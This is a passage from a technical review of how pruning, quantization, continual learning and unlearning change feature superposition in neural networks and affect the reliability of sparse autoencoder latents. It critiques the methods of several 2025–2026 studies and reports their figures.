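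The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until fewer than 17% of the weights remained, and accuracy began to fall at the same point. With only 11% of the weights remaining, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept.

If retraining had made many units respond to extra concepts, their activations would have spread beyond the labelled regions and the count should have fallen. But the 5% threshold is lenient, so some units could have gained a concept and still passed. Frankle and Bau removed individual weights and kept every unit, and they suggest that removing whole filters might give a different result. Before each round of retraining, they reset the remaining weights to values from early in training, which gave the network more freedom to reorganise than ordinary fine-tuning would.

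### Whether removed neurons could return

Lo and colleagues set the weights of the removed neurons to zero once, before retraining, and do not mention keeping them at zero afterward. Their pseudocode allows removed neurons to be among those that relearn the concept, though the layer comparisons count only the surviving neurons. A figure caption describes the removed neurons as inactive, which suggests that they stayed inactive in at least one experiment.

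Whether a neuron can recover depends on which of its weights are zero. The gradient for its incoming weights passes through its outgoing weights, and the gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to its activation. If its incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero, both gradients are zero and the neuron stays inactive. If only the incoming weights are zero, training can rebuild them. The paper does not specify which weights are zero.

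If the removed neurons recovered, the network regained its old size, and the experiment did not test the effect of reduced capacity. If they stayed inactive, the network had half as many neurons but may also have kept fewer features. Lo and colleagues tested only name recognition, so the retrained models could have lost much of their other knowledge undetected. The results therefore do not show whether features per dimension rose.

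### Skills that share neurons

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) used a cleaner design to study whether pruning can keep one skill and remove another. The networks had two hidden layers and received 18 task bits and 6 control bits. Each control bit was assigned three task bits of its own. When one control bit was on, the network had to report whether the number of ones among that control bit's task bits was odd or even. When several were on, it had to count the ones across all of their task bits together and report whether the total was odd or even.

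The training data contained two families of tasks. One had a separate task for each of control bits 0, 1 and 2, plus a composite task with all three on. The other had the same for control bits 3, 4 and 5. Michaud and colleagues wanted to keep the network's ability to do the first composite task and remove its ability to do the second. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the first composite task, then removed neurons starting with those whose removal changed it least.

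After pruning, the researchers trained the network for 1,000 steps on composite examples only. They deleted the pruned neurons or held their weights at zero, so these neurons could not return. They also judged 1,000 steps too few to learn a composite task from scratch, so any recovery had to come from mechanisms that survived pruning.

In a separate experiment, Michaud and colleagues showed how hard composite tasks are to learn alone. They used a larger version with four control bits, each referring to four task bits. None of 40 networks learned the composite task from its own examples within two billion samples. When the data also included the four simpler tasks, 27 of 40 learned it. The retraining in Lo and colleagues' experiment had no such obstacle, because the network could learn location names directly from the training data.

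The results depended on the random seed. In some networks, Michaud and colleagues could remove the second skill by pruning as much as possible while keeping the first skill recoverable to 98% accuracy. In others, a little training still recovered part of the second skill after this pruning. Some neurons mattered for tasks in both families, so no choice of neurons to prune could cleanly separate the two skills.

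The experiment shows that polysemanticity can make pruning an unreliable way to remove a skill. It doesn't show that pruning and retraining cause polysemanticity, because those shared neurons existed before pruning. The experiment also gives a reason to test removal on several networks, since success on one seed may not carry over to another.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to separate the skills by training with a penalty on whole neurons, called the group lasso:

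R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias. The inner sum adds their squares, so R is the sum of the groups' lengths. Like an L1 penalty, R pushes each group toward zero with a force that doesn't weaken as the weights shrink, so it can drive whole neurons to zero.

They trained the networks for 10,000 steps on the first composite task with this penalty. Afterwards, they could prune more neurons without losing the first skill, and no level of pruning recovered the second. They do not report a control with the same additional training but no penalty, so it is unclear how much of the forgetting the penalty caused.

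The result suggests that shrinking a network does not necessarily make its skills share neurons. Here, the training did not reward keeping the second skill, and the penalty encouraged clearing neurons that the first skill did not need. A developer who wanted to keep nearly all of a model's abilities could clear far fewer neurons.

### Pruning a language model to one domain

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in Python code. Removing neurons quickly raised the loss, but moderate training on Python brought it back down. The group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly reduced its performance. Pruning directly and then retraining seemed more efficient.

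In one comparison, two models each lost 50% of their neurons and 20% of the dimensions of their residual streams. One lost the parts with the lowest estimated importance for Python, and the other lost random parts. The model pruned by importance did better immediately after pruning. With retraining, it had returned to the original loss of about 1.3 by step 5,365, when the randomly pruned model's loss was 1.301.

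Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model does not seem to have separate groups of "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that their method can find. The method estimates each part's importance from gradients, because removing the parts one at a time would take too long. The logarithms of the estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual stream dimensions, so pruning those dimensions by estimated importance was close to random.

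The recovery also does not show that the model packed its old features into less space. The model only had to regain its performance on Python, so it could have dropped features it didn't need for Python. Michaud and colleagues did not test the pruned model outside Python, and acknowledge that such tests would have made the study more complete.

### Learning one task after another

Continual learning trains a network on a series of tasks. Later tasks can compete with earlier ones for capacity even though no neurons are removed. In a toy model by Masip and colleagues, old features could fade and overlap more as the network learned new tasks. Adding readouts increased both effects, and adding layers to the encoder made the loss of capacity much worse.

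Masip and colleagues also varied how later tasks used the old features. The table shows results when every feature was active in every task. A fresh readout is a new linear probe, so its loss shows how much information became harder to read, not just how badly the old readout fits.

| Use of the old features in later tasks | Accuracy lost with the old readout | Accuracy lost with a fresh readout |
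|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 21% | Almost none |
| Opposite | 33% | 16% |

When later tasks used the features in the same way, the feature vectors grew about 44% longer. The features stayed readable, but the old readout was calibrated for shorter vectors. This resembles a frozen SAE that no longer fits a network whose features are otherwise intact.

When the use was opposite, the vectors also grew by about 44%, and the features' capacity rose. Yet even a newly trained readout was less accurate. Masip and colleagues suggest that training rearranged the features so that their interference no longer cancelled out. Average capacity can therefore rise while particular information becomes harder to recover.

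Masip and colleagues trained an image transformer on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each. When each task had its own output, features in the last layer mainly faded. To check whether the old readouts caused the forgetting, they built new ones from the features' current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped little on the others, so fading was probably the main cause.

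In the two earlier layers they examined, important features gained capacity as the network learned more tasks. Looking only at the last layer would have missed this. But their crosscoder had only 192 latents for 128 dimensions, so it could not find more than 1.5 features per dimension. It could track the selected features but could not have detected a large increase in the total number of features.

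Wasilewski and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of tasks, and overlap between features grew as each task added new ones. The networks had to fit signals generated from 50 features into nine dimensions in one setting and five in another. Overlap might have risen just as much if a network had learned all the tasks at once. Wasilewski and colleagues do not report that control, so their result does not separate the effect of repeated retraining from the effect of having more features. A fair comparison would require training one network on the tasks in sequence and another on all of them together, then measuring the angles between the same features in both.

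None of these continual-learning experiments measured overlap in a language model. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen SAE during continual learning in language models, but to limit how much existing features drift.

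## Language models: pruned or quantized

Developers can make a trained language model cheaper to run by pruning it or by quantizing it, which means rounding its weights so that each takes less memory. Both kinds of compression can interfere with safety tools. Researchers usually build SAEs for the original model, but a monitor that relies on SAE latents may run on a compressed copy.

Some researchers test this by training a new SAE on the compressed model and checking whether the original latents reappear. Others keep the original SAE frozen and check whether its latents still respond to the same text. The studies below compressed each model once and did not retrain it, so the network could not reorganise its features.

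They used three pruning methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it acts on, then removes the weights with the smallest products. SparseGPT also accounts for how the inputs vary together and, in its usual form, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

### New SAEs on pruned models

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) builds on a 2026 study by Borobia and others, who trained new SAEs on pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They removed up to 60% of the weights, by magnitude or with Wanda. They counted a latent as surviving if the SAE for the pruned model had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction.

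Wanda preserved up to 3.7 times as many latents as magnitude pruning. Surprisingly, rare latents survived better than frequent ones. Borobia and others divided the latents into five groups by how often they were active, and in 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. They concluded that pruning destroys generic features and spares specialised ones.

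When two SAEs were trained on the same unpruned model from different random seeds, only 1% to 4% of their latents matched. Between SAEs trained on the unpruned model and on lightly pruned ones, 50% to 80% matched. Similarity between the models cannot alone explain the higher rate, because the first comparison used the same model for both SAEs. The SAEs in the second comparison must have had something else in common, most likely their starting weights.

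Suppose a latent starts with length one, and training moves it a distance r in each SAE. If the two movements are at right angles to the starting direction and to each other, the cosine between the final directions is

1/(1 + r²)

At r = 0.5 the cosine is 0.8, although the two latents have learned nothing in common. They would pass Paulo and Belrose's cutoff of 0.7 for any r up to about 0.65.

A shared starting point could also explain why rare latents match best. Training mostly changes a latent on inputs that activate it, so a rare latent stays closer to where it began. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite pattern in comparisons across seeds, where there is no shared starting point. The latents that failed to reappear were mostly rare ones.

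The agreement between seeds was also much lower than the 30% to 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, possibly because the matching rule was stricter or the SAEs had not trained long enough to move far from their random starting weights. As a control, researchers could match an SAE for the original model with an SAE for the pruned model that started from a different seed. If the shared starting weights explain the matches, the survival rate should fall to a few percent. This objection applies less to Wanda's advantage over magnitude pruning, because the shared starting weights would have raised the survival rate equally for both methods.

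Matching latents one to one can also make a feature look lost when one SAE splits it across several latents and the other represents it with a single latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) therefore supports comparing groups of latents and whole dictionaries as well as individual latents.

Borobia and others also removed single latents and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. Removing latents that had survived pruning changed the predictions no more than removing those that had not. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for one group and 0.696 for the other. But these changes are very large for removing one latent out of 9,216. Most of the change probably came from replacing the activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which would affect both groups equally and hide any difference between them.

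### A model that is easier to reconstruct because it is failing

The table shows how the new SAEs' reconstruction error, measured as the share of variance left unexplained, changes as a model loses weights.

| Model and pruning method | No weights removed | 30% removed | 50% removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda | 36.7% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 24.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude | 36.7% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 35.1% |
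| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda | 40.9% | 40.2% | 37.9% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude | 40.9% | 37.7% | 43.9% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda | 35.6% | 37.3% | 37.6% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude | 35.6% | – | 48.7% | – |

In Gemma 3, removing 60% of the weights with Wanda cut the SAE's error by about a third, but the model had practically stopped working. Its perplexity was above 110,000, which means it predicted the next token no better than a uniform guess among 110,000 of the roughly 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

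Borobia and others suggest that pruning concentrated the activations in fewer dimensions, which would lower the SAE error whether or not the features were less crowded. Gorton and Lewis took lower SAE error as a sign of less superposition, but it can also be a sign of a failing model. In Llama, pruning raised the error instead, so the direction of the effect depends on the model.

### How far a frozen SAE's error can rise

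A frozen SAE avoids the problem of random seeds because it applies the same latents to both models. It can still fail if pruning moves the activations away from those it was trained on. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) derives a limit on how much the SAE's reconstruction error can increase.

Take a layer with input x_in and output x = Wx_in. Pruning changes the weights by ΔW, so the output moves by ΔWx_in. Suppose that whenever the SAE's input moves by some distance, its reconstruction moves at most L times as far. The reconstruction error is the distance between the two. One end of that distance moves by ‖ΔWx_in‖ and the other by at most L times as much, so the error grows by at most (1 + L)‖ΔWx_in‖. Averaging the squares over many inputs gives

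√(error after pruning) ≤ √(error before pruning) + (1 + L)ε

Both errors are mean squared errors, and ε² is the average squared length of the movement:

ε² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

The entry of Σ for inputs i and j is the average of their product, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Gupte and colleagues call ε² the perturbation energy. For a neuron that loses several weights, ε² is the product of wᵢwⱼ and the average of xᵢxⱼ, summed over all pairs (i, j) of removed weights, including i = j.

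The pruning methods differ in how much of this sum they use. Magnitude pruning ignores the inputs and minimises the sum of wᵢ². Wanda includes the average squared size of each input but leaves out the terms for pairs of different inputs. SparseGPT approximately minimises the whole sum.

The table shows a neuron with six inputs that has to lose two weights. Inputs 5 and 6 have a correlation of 0.98. All other pairs are uncorrelated, and every input averages zero.

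| Input | Weight | Typical size of the input | Squared weight | Squared weight times squared input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Magnitude pruning removes weights 1 and 2, which gives a perturbation energy of 0.72. Wanda removes weights 3 and 4, which gives 0.13. The best choice is to remove weights 5 and 6, which gives only 0.01. These two weights have opposite signs and nearly always receive the same input, so their contributions almost cancel.

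### Where the bound stops predicting the damage

Gupte and colleagues measured the perturbation energy in Gemma-2-2B after removing half of its weights. They also applied Gemma Scope SAEs, a public set trained on the original model, to every layer. The percentages in the table are relative to the variance the SAEs explained before pruning.

| Layers | Energy: magnitude | Energy: Wanda | Energy: SparseGPT | Explained variance lost: magnitude | Lost: Wanda | Lost: SparseGPT |
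|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nine | 57 | 32 | 27 | 6.2% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Middle nine | 47 | 21 | 21 | 11.2% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| Last eight | 54 | 26 | 25 | 13.1% | 1.3% | 3.4% |

Magnitude pruning had about twice the energy of the other methods and did the most damage, as the theory suggests. But SparseGPT had slightly lower energy than Wanda and did more damage in all three groups. This contradicts the statement by Gupte and colleagues that the ranking by energy exactly mirrors the damage. It is still consistent with the bound, which limits the damage but doesn't predict its actual size.

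The middle layers had the lowest energy but lost more explained variance than the first nine under every method. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to damage that the residual stream carries forward from earlier layers. Their energy figures cover only the change caused by each layer's own weights. They do not report the total change in an SAE's input activations, which is the relevant quantity for the SAE.

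They also conclude that middle layers are the most vulnerable. For explained variance, this holds under Wanda and SparseGPT, but magnitude pruning did more damage in the last layers.

Another problem is that the bound requires a finite L, which Gemma Scope SAEs do not have. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) mentions that these SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU. It outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then jumps to the input's value, so a tiny change in the activations can switch a latent fully on or off. The bound therefore does not strictly apply to the main experiments, though it may still be a useful guide if few latents are close to their thresholds.

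### Good reconstruction, less useful latents

An SAE can reconstruct activations well while its individual latents become less useful. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* tests for this with SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations.

One of the tests, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that relies partly on an irrelevant cue, such as using a person's gender to identify their profession. The researchers switch off the ten latents most closely tied to that cue. A score of 1 means this removes the cue's entire effect. The other test, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the latents for one class. Its score is high if this harms a probe for that class much more than probes for other classes.

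| Gemma-2-2B, average over layers | Explained variance | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.045 |
| Half pruned, Wanda | 0.863 | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| Half pruned, SparseGPT | 0.847 | 0.230 | 0.033 |
| Half pruned, magnitude | 0.793 | 0.182 | 0.013 |

Pruning with Wanda reduced explained variance by 2%, spurious correlation removal by 12% and targeted probe perturbation by 27%. A developer who checked only explained variance, which measures reconstruction, would miss most of the change.

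The last score is small even for the original model, and it is noisy. In the first three layers, it was higher after magnitude pruning than before pruning. Gupte and colleagues write that their ranking of the methods holds in every layer and on every metric, but these layers are exceptions.

The low scores of Gupte and colleagues' magnitude-pruned model may also reflect the model's collapse more than the limits of the SAE. When Duan removed only 40% of Gemma-2-2B's weights by magnitude, perplexity rose from under 500 to over 8,000. Gupte and colleagues removed 50%. They describe all three of their pruned models as functional but give no perplexity for the magnitude-pruned one.

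Results also varied between models. In Pythia-70M, explained variance fell from 0.948 to 0.871 under Wanda and to 0.559 under magnitude pruning. In Mistral-7B, it rose slightly under both Wanda and SparseGPT, so the SAEs reconstructed the pruned model's activations better than the original model's, on which they were trained. As with Gemma 3, this may mean only that the pruned model's activations were simpler.

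The way the error is calculated can affect the result more than pruning does. Gupte and colleagues used Wanda to remove half of the weights in Gemma-2-2B, and the frozen SAE at layer 12 then left about 15% of the variance unexplained. Borobia and others report less than 2.5% for official Gemma Scope SAEs at the same level of pruning, about twice the figure before pruning. The gap between the two studies probably comes from differences in the formulas or the text used.

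Gupte and colleagues also tried pruning early layers less than late ones, to protect the activations that later layers depend on. At the same average sparsity, this lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. They did not report whether the frozen SAEs also worked better.

### Keeping the old SAE or training a new one

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* concludes that an SAE may not need retraining after its model is pruned. In tests on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, with half of each model's weights removed by Wanda, the original SAE worked about as well as a new one.

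The results for the residual stream in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show why this conclusion does not follow. Both scores below come from switching off ten latents.

| | Original SAE | New SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.243 | 0.047 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Latents active per token | 82 | 4,659 |

The original SAE used 82 latents on each token and the new one used 57 times as many, so the new one was hardly sparse. It had more active latents than the layer has dimensions (2,304), as did Bal's SAEs that reconstructed well but missed most features. Switching off ten latents would naturally do less in the new SAE than in the original. The original SAE beat a poorly trained replacement, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do against a well-trained one.

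The same problem affects the other parts of the model that the study examined. On the output of the MLP layer, the new SAE had 4,514 active latents and the original had 128. That comparison is also flawed because the two SAEs must have been tested on different text or different versions of the model. Without any SAE, the model's loss was 5.06 in the test of the original SAE and 3.13 in the test of the new one.

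Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili also pruned the original SAE itself. Removing a quarter of its weights left explained variance at 0.867, and removing half lowered it to 0.828. In GPT-2 Small, they could remove up to 90% of an SAE's weights with only a slight rise in reconstruction loss on the MLP output and the residual stream. They see pruning as a low-compute alternative to retraining. The small rise could also mean that reconstruction loss is too weak a test of SAE quality, as the nearly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues suggest.

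A fair test would give both SAEs the same number of latents, with the same number active at once. It would also need a second SAE for the *unpruned* model as a baseline, trained with the same budget as the new one.

### Rounding the weights

Duan applied frozen SAEs to quantized versions of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The simplest quantization method rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, which extend up to the size of the largest weight feeding the same output. A weight can take about 255 values with 8 bits and about 63 with 6 bits. At 6 bits, rounding changes a weight by at most 1.6% of that largest weight.

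The perturbation energy also applies to quantization, where ΔW is the rounding error. Removing one bit doubles the distance between quantization levels, which should roughly quadruple the energy. Duan's measurements of Gemma's weights are consistent with this prediction: the mean squared rounding error grew by a factor of 3.8 to 4.5 for each bit removed.

Duan ran the same text through the original and the quantized model and calculated, for each latent, the correlation between its two sets of activations. The analysis included only latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model. Duan classed a latent as surviving if its correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

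A rare latent that is either on or off can illustrate these thresholds. If it stops responding to 10% of the tokens that used to activate it and responds to an equal number of new ones, its correlation is about 0.9. If half of its tokens change this way, the correlation is about 0.5. A degraded latent can therefore still be useful for some purposes. But correlation ignores scale, so a latent whose activations all fell by half would count as fully intact, even though a monitor with a fixed alarm level could stop working.

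| | Pythia: latents that survived | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: latents that survived | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 bits | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 bits | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 bits | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 bits | 14.5% | +371% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved although 18.7% of the active SAE latents degraded. At 6 bits, only 51.3% survived. Perplexity rose by 4.0% when Duan divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, but fell by 3.5% when the model could see more of the preceding text. A developer who judged the model by perplexity would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the SAE.

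However, Gemma's perplexity before any rounding was strangely high for this model, at 459 with the short blocks and 46 with the longer context. Rounding is more likely to improve a model by accident when the model starts out performing badly. The improvement at 7 bits recurred on five samples of text, but all five used the same rounded weights, so they do not show that rounding would help a model that was working normally. Pythia's perplexity got worse with every bit removed, although at 7 bits the rise was small compared with the loss of latents.

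The results also depended heavily on the layer. The Pythia figures in the table come from the output of the fifth of six blocks. When Duan repeated the test after the third block, 99.95% of the latents survived at 6 bits and 94.7% at 5 bits. The 6-bit result shows almost no damage at that layer, so it is weak support for Duan's claim that the second test confirms the finding is not specific to one layer. We would expect this difference between layers if errors build up from block to block.

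The survival rate also depends on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of the latents survived at a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% at 0.95. The rate is therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for counting how many latents still work.

### Which latents fail

Strong latents survived much more often than weak ones. Duan divided the latents into four groups by their highest activation in the original model. At 6 bits, the survival rate rose from 13% in the weakest group to 96% in the strongest for Pythia, and from 5% to 92% for Gemma. Rounding disturbs every latent a little, which matters less when its activation is large.

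In Duan's data, latents that were active more often also failed more often. This agrees with the result of Borobia and others, and a shared starting seed cannot explain it here because there is only one SAE. The finding therefore gives some independent support to the idea that rarely active latents are more robust, though the original evidence for it is weak.

Strength may still largely explain why rarer latents survive better, other things being equal. Duan predicted survival from four statistics, including each latent's average activation over all tokens and how rarely it is active. If two latents have the same average, the rarer one must be stronger when it is active, and stronger latents survive better.

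Individual coefficients in this model are also hard to interpret because one of the statistics, "concentration", adds no information. It is the highest activation divided by the average, so on the logarithmic scale Duan used, it equals the difference between two of the other statistics. The predictions were very good, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. A developer could use such a model to identify the monitors most at risk before compressing anything.

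Duan also compared quantization with magnitude pruning that raised perplexity by a similar amount, which meant removing 17.5% of Pythia's weights and 16.25% of Gemma's. The two methods largely harmed the same latents. In Gemma, 48.7% of the active latents did not survive rounding to 6 bits and 61.4% did not survive pruning, and almost every latent that failed under quantization also failed under pruning. The overlap, measured as the number of latents that failed under both methods divided by the number that failed under either, was 0.79. It would have been about 0.37 by chance, and the maximum possible for sets of these sizes was 0.793.

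This suggests that any change to the weights can degrade some latents, perhaps including the small changes made by fine-tuning. Duan did not test whether degraded latents can still be used to detect or steer the model's behaviour.

### Why the number of features per dimension is still unknown

A frozen SAE cannot measure a change in features per dimension, because the number of its latents and the angles between them stay the same whatever happens to the model. If two features moved closer together, their latents might interfere more, but noisier activations would also cause this.

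The new SAEs of Borobia and others could have revealed more, but their size was fixed at eight latents per dimension of the layer, both before and after pruning. Almost all of the latents remained active. In Gemma 3, all 9,216 were active in every condition, including the one in which the model had practically stopped working, so counting active latents would not reveal the change.

Applying Bereska and colleagues' effective-feature count to the same SAEs could give a different result, but it would be worth doing only for models that still predict text well.

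There is also little theoretical reason to expect features to be packed more densely in these experiments. Removing or rounding individual weights does not change the number of dimensions, and without retraining, compression mostly adds errors to the existing arrangement of features.

Researchers could test whether features have merely moved by running the original and compressed models on the same text and fitting a linear map from the compressed activations back to the original ones. If the frozen SAE worked again after this correction, most of its latents would have failed because the coordinates changed, not because the information was lost. If it still failed, researchers could train probes on labelled examples to check whether the missing features were still readable in some other way.

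To test whether superposition rises, researchers would need to retrain the pruned model until it recovered on a broad range of text, not just on one task. They could then train SAEs of several sizes on that model and on an unpruned copy given the same extra training. If the pruned model's SAEs needed more latents per dimension to reach the same quality across several seeds, that would be evidence of increased superposition.

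## Models compared before and after unlearning or safety training

Unlearning and safety training continue a model's training, unlike one-off compression, so they can rearrange its features, remove some or add new ones. Researchers have looked for these changes in image transformers and in language models with up to nine billion parameters.

### Restoring a class that a network has unlearned

In the toy model of Samanta and colleagues, masking silenced a feature's output but left its direction in the hidden layer. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in a vision transformer, using 12 unlearning methods. The network had learned general image features from the large dataset ImageNet-21K. The researchers fine-tuned it on ten classes and then made it unlearn one, such as the birds in CIFAR-10.

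Using SAEs at layers 8, 9 and 10, they picked 20 latents specific to birds. Switching these latents off lowered accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and hardly affected the other classes. They then ran each bird image through both the original and the unlearned network, and set each of the 20 latents in the unlearned one to

z_unlearned + 10(z_original − z_unlearned)

If the rest of the network now recognised the bird, they concluded that unlearning had suppressed the class without deleting it.

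| Unlearning method | Accuracy on birds | After restoring layer 8 | After restoring layer 9 | After restoring layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels for birds | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn, which changes selected weights | 0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| Retraining the pretrained network without birds | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

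Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress a class, while EU-K deletes it. The formula makes this doubtful because it adds ten times the difference between the two networks, so a latent that unlearning did not change gets no boost. A network that kept its bird features and masked only the output, as in the toy model, would show no restoration and count as a deletion. This could explain the result for EU-K, which in its original form retrains a network's last few layers from scratch and keeps the earlier ones fixed. If the SAE was applied to one of the fixed layers, the bird features there have not changed.

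High restoration is also ambiguous, because the restored values come from the original network. It shows that the unlearned network's later layers still respond to bird features, but not that its earlier layers still compute them.

The retrained network's output layer was never trained on an image labelled as a bird, yet after restoration the network classified nearly all of the images as birds. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features left over from pretraining, which would explain why the network has bird features but not how it links them to the right label. Perhaps training only lowered the bird output on the other nine classes, so a large shift in an unfamiliar direction left that output the highest.

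Probing the unlearned network's own activations would be a more direct test. Neither test would measure density, because each tracks one class rather than the total number of features.

### Unlearning can require new features

In theory, deleting a feature frees room for others. But Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that deleting training data can require a network to learn a new feature. They compare unlearned networks with networks retrained without the deleted data.

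In their example, every input contains a shortcut that reveals the label (+1 or −1) and two numbers whose product carries a second signal. Suppose the data to forget are 1% of the total. In that 1%, the product has size 0.99 and the opposite sign to the label. In the other 99%, it has size 0.01 and the same sign as the label. These contributions cancel on average, so a network trained on all the data relies on the shortcut. Without the 1%, the product predicts the label, and with long enough training the retrained network relies on it almost entirely.

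Training on random labels for the forgotten examples does not produce this switch. If the forgotten examples are a fraction ε of the data, the shortcut ends up (1 − ε)/(2ε) times as strong as the new feature, or about 50 times as strong when ε is 1%. In the retrained network, this ratio falls to zero.

Dolgova and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes from a small vision transformer, training 20 networks for each method. None of the methods closely recovered the retrained networks' features on the forgotten images. Some left the features close to the original network's, and others moved them away without bringing them closer to the retrained network's.

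The missing features mattered for other tasks. The researchers froze each network and trained a new output layer to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% for retrained networks and 89.7% for the original ones, but 75.5% for networks unlearned with the random-label method, which had lost the most features. Adding the missing features back to networks unlearned with SalUn recovered most of their lost accuracy, while adding random features did not.

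These results show which features a network has, but not how densely it packs them. Dolgova and colleagues define features from the leading principal components of the activations. Principal components are at right angles to one another, so a network can never have more of them than it has dimensions, and superposition cannot occur under this definition.

### Entities with nearly the same direction

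Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, tested whether making a language model forget some entities, such as brands, medical terms or groups of people, damages its knowledge of others. They recorded the model's activations at each entity's name in several standard questions and rescaled these activations to vary equally in all directions. They call two entities superposed if the cosine between their activations is at least 0.9 in some layer.

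They then made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B unlearn sets of entities and had another model score their answers about entities outside those sets on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average drops in that score.

| Entities the model unlearned | Drop for the overlapping entities | Drop for unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for high overlap | 0.331 | 0.082 |
| Same number, chosen at random | 0.052 | 0.027 |

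Overlap therefore predicts collateral damage well. The comparison matched the number of entities, though not how thoroughly the model forgot them.

It is less clear whether this overlap is superposition in the strict sense. Two features with a cosine of 0.9 would be very hard to tell apart, and features in a large layer can overlap far less. An entity's activations are also a sum of many features, so two entities that share most of their features can have nearly the same activations. However, Li and colleagues write that overlapping entities need not be related in meaning, which counts against the simplest version of the shared-features explanation.

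The study measured the cosines between directions before unlearning and the damage afterwards. The results show that existing overlap makes unlearning less precise, but not that unlearning increases overlap. Recomputing the same cosines on the unlearned models would test whether it does.

### Overlap that depends on the dictionary

The advice to compare networks under identical SAE settings also applies to measurements of overlap between latents. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, show how much dictionary size matters. They fine-tuned four language models on facts about fictional authors and trained SAEs of five sizes on every layer. They measured overlap for each author as the number of latents active on both questions about that author and questions about others, divided by the number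 active on either.

| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.944 |
| About 16,000 | 0.965 | 0.844 | 0.871 | 0.343 |
| About 64,000 | 0.964 | 0.805 | 0.801 | 0.331 |

Hatua and colleagues treat high overlap as a sign of polysemanticity. By that measure, Llama is much less polysemantic in the second row than in the first, although the model is the same. The measure counts a latent as active if it fires even once, so it probably also depends on the number of questions.

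They unlearned an author by turning down the latents most specific to that author while the model was running. In GPT-2 Large with the smallest dictionary, this raised the loss on questions about that author 1.1 times as much as on other questions. With the largest dictionary, the ratio was 5.5. In GPT-2 Small, the ratio fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0. This kind of unlearning does not change the weights, so it cannot change how the model packs its features.

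Even a wide SAE may miss narrow knowledge. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) point out that minimizing reconstruction error favors capturing whatever contributes most to the squared activations. In a Qwen model, they found the three strongest directions in background text. They removed these directions from the activations for the authors to be forgotten, then found the three strongest that remained. The background directions had about 329 times as much energy (variation in the activations) as these. If unlearning removed only a few features of one author, a count of latents might not change.

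### Base-model SAEs on chat models

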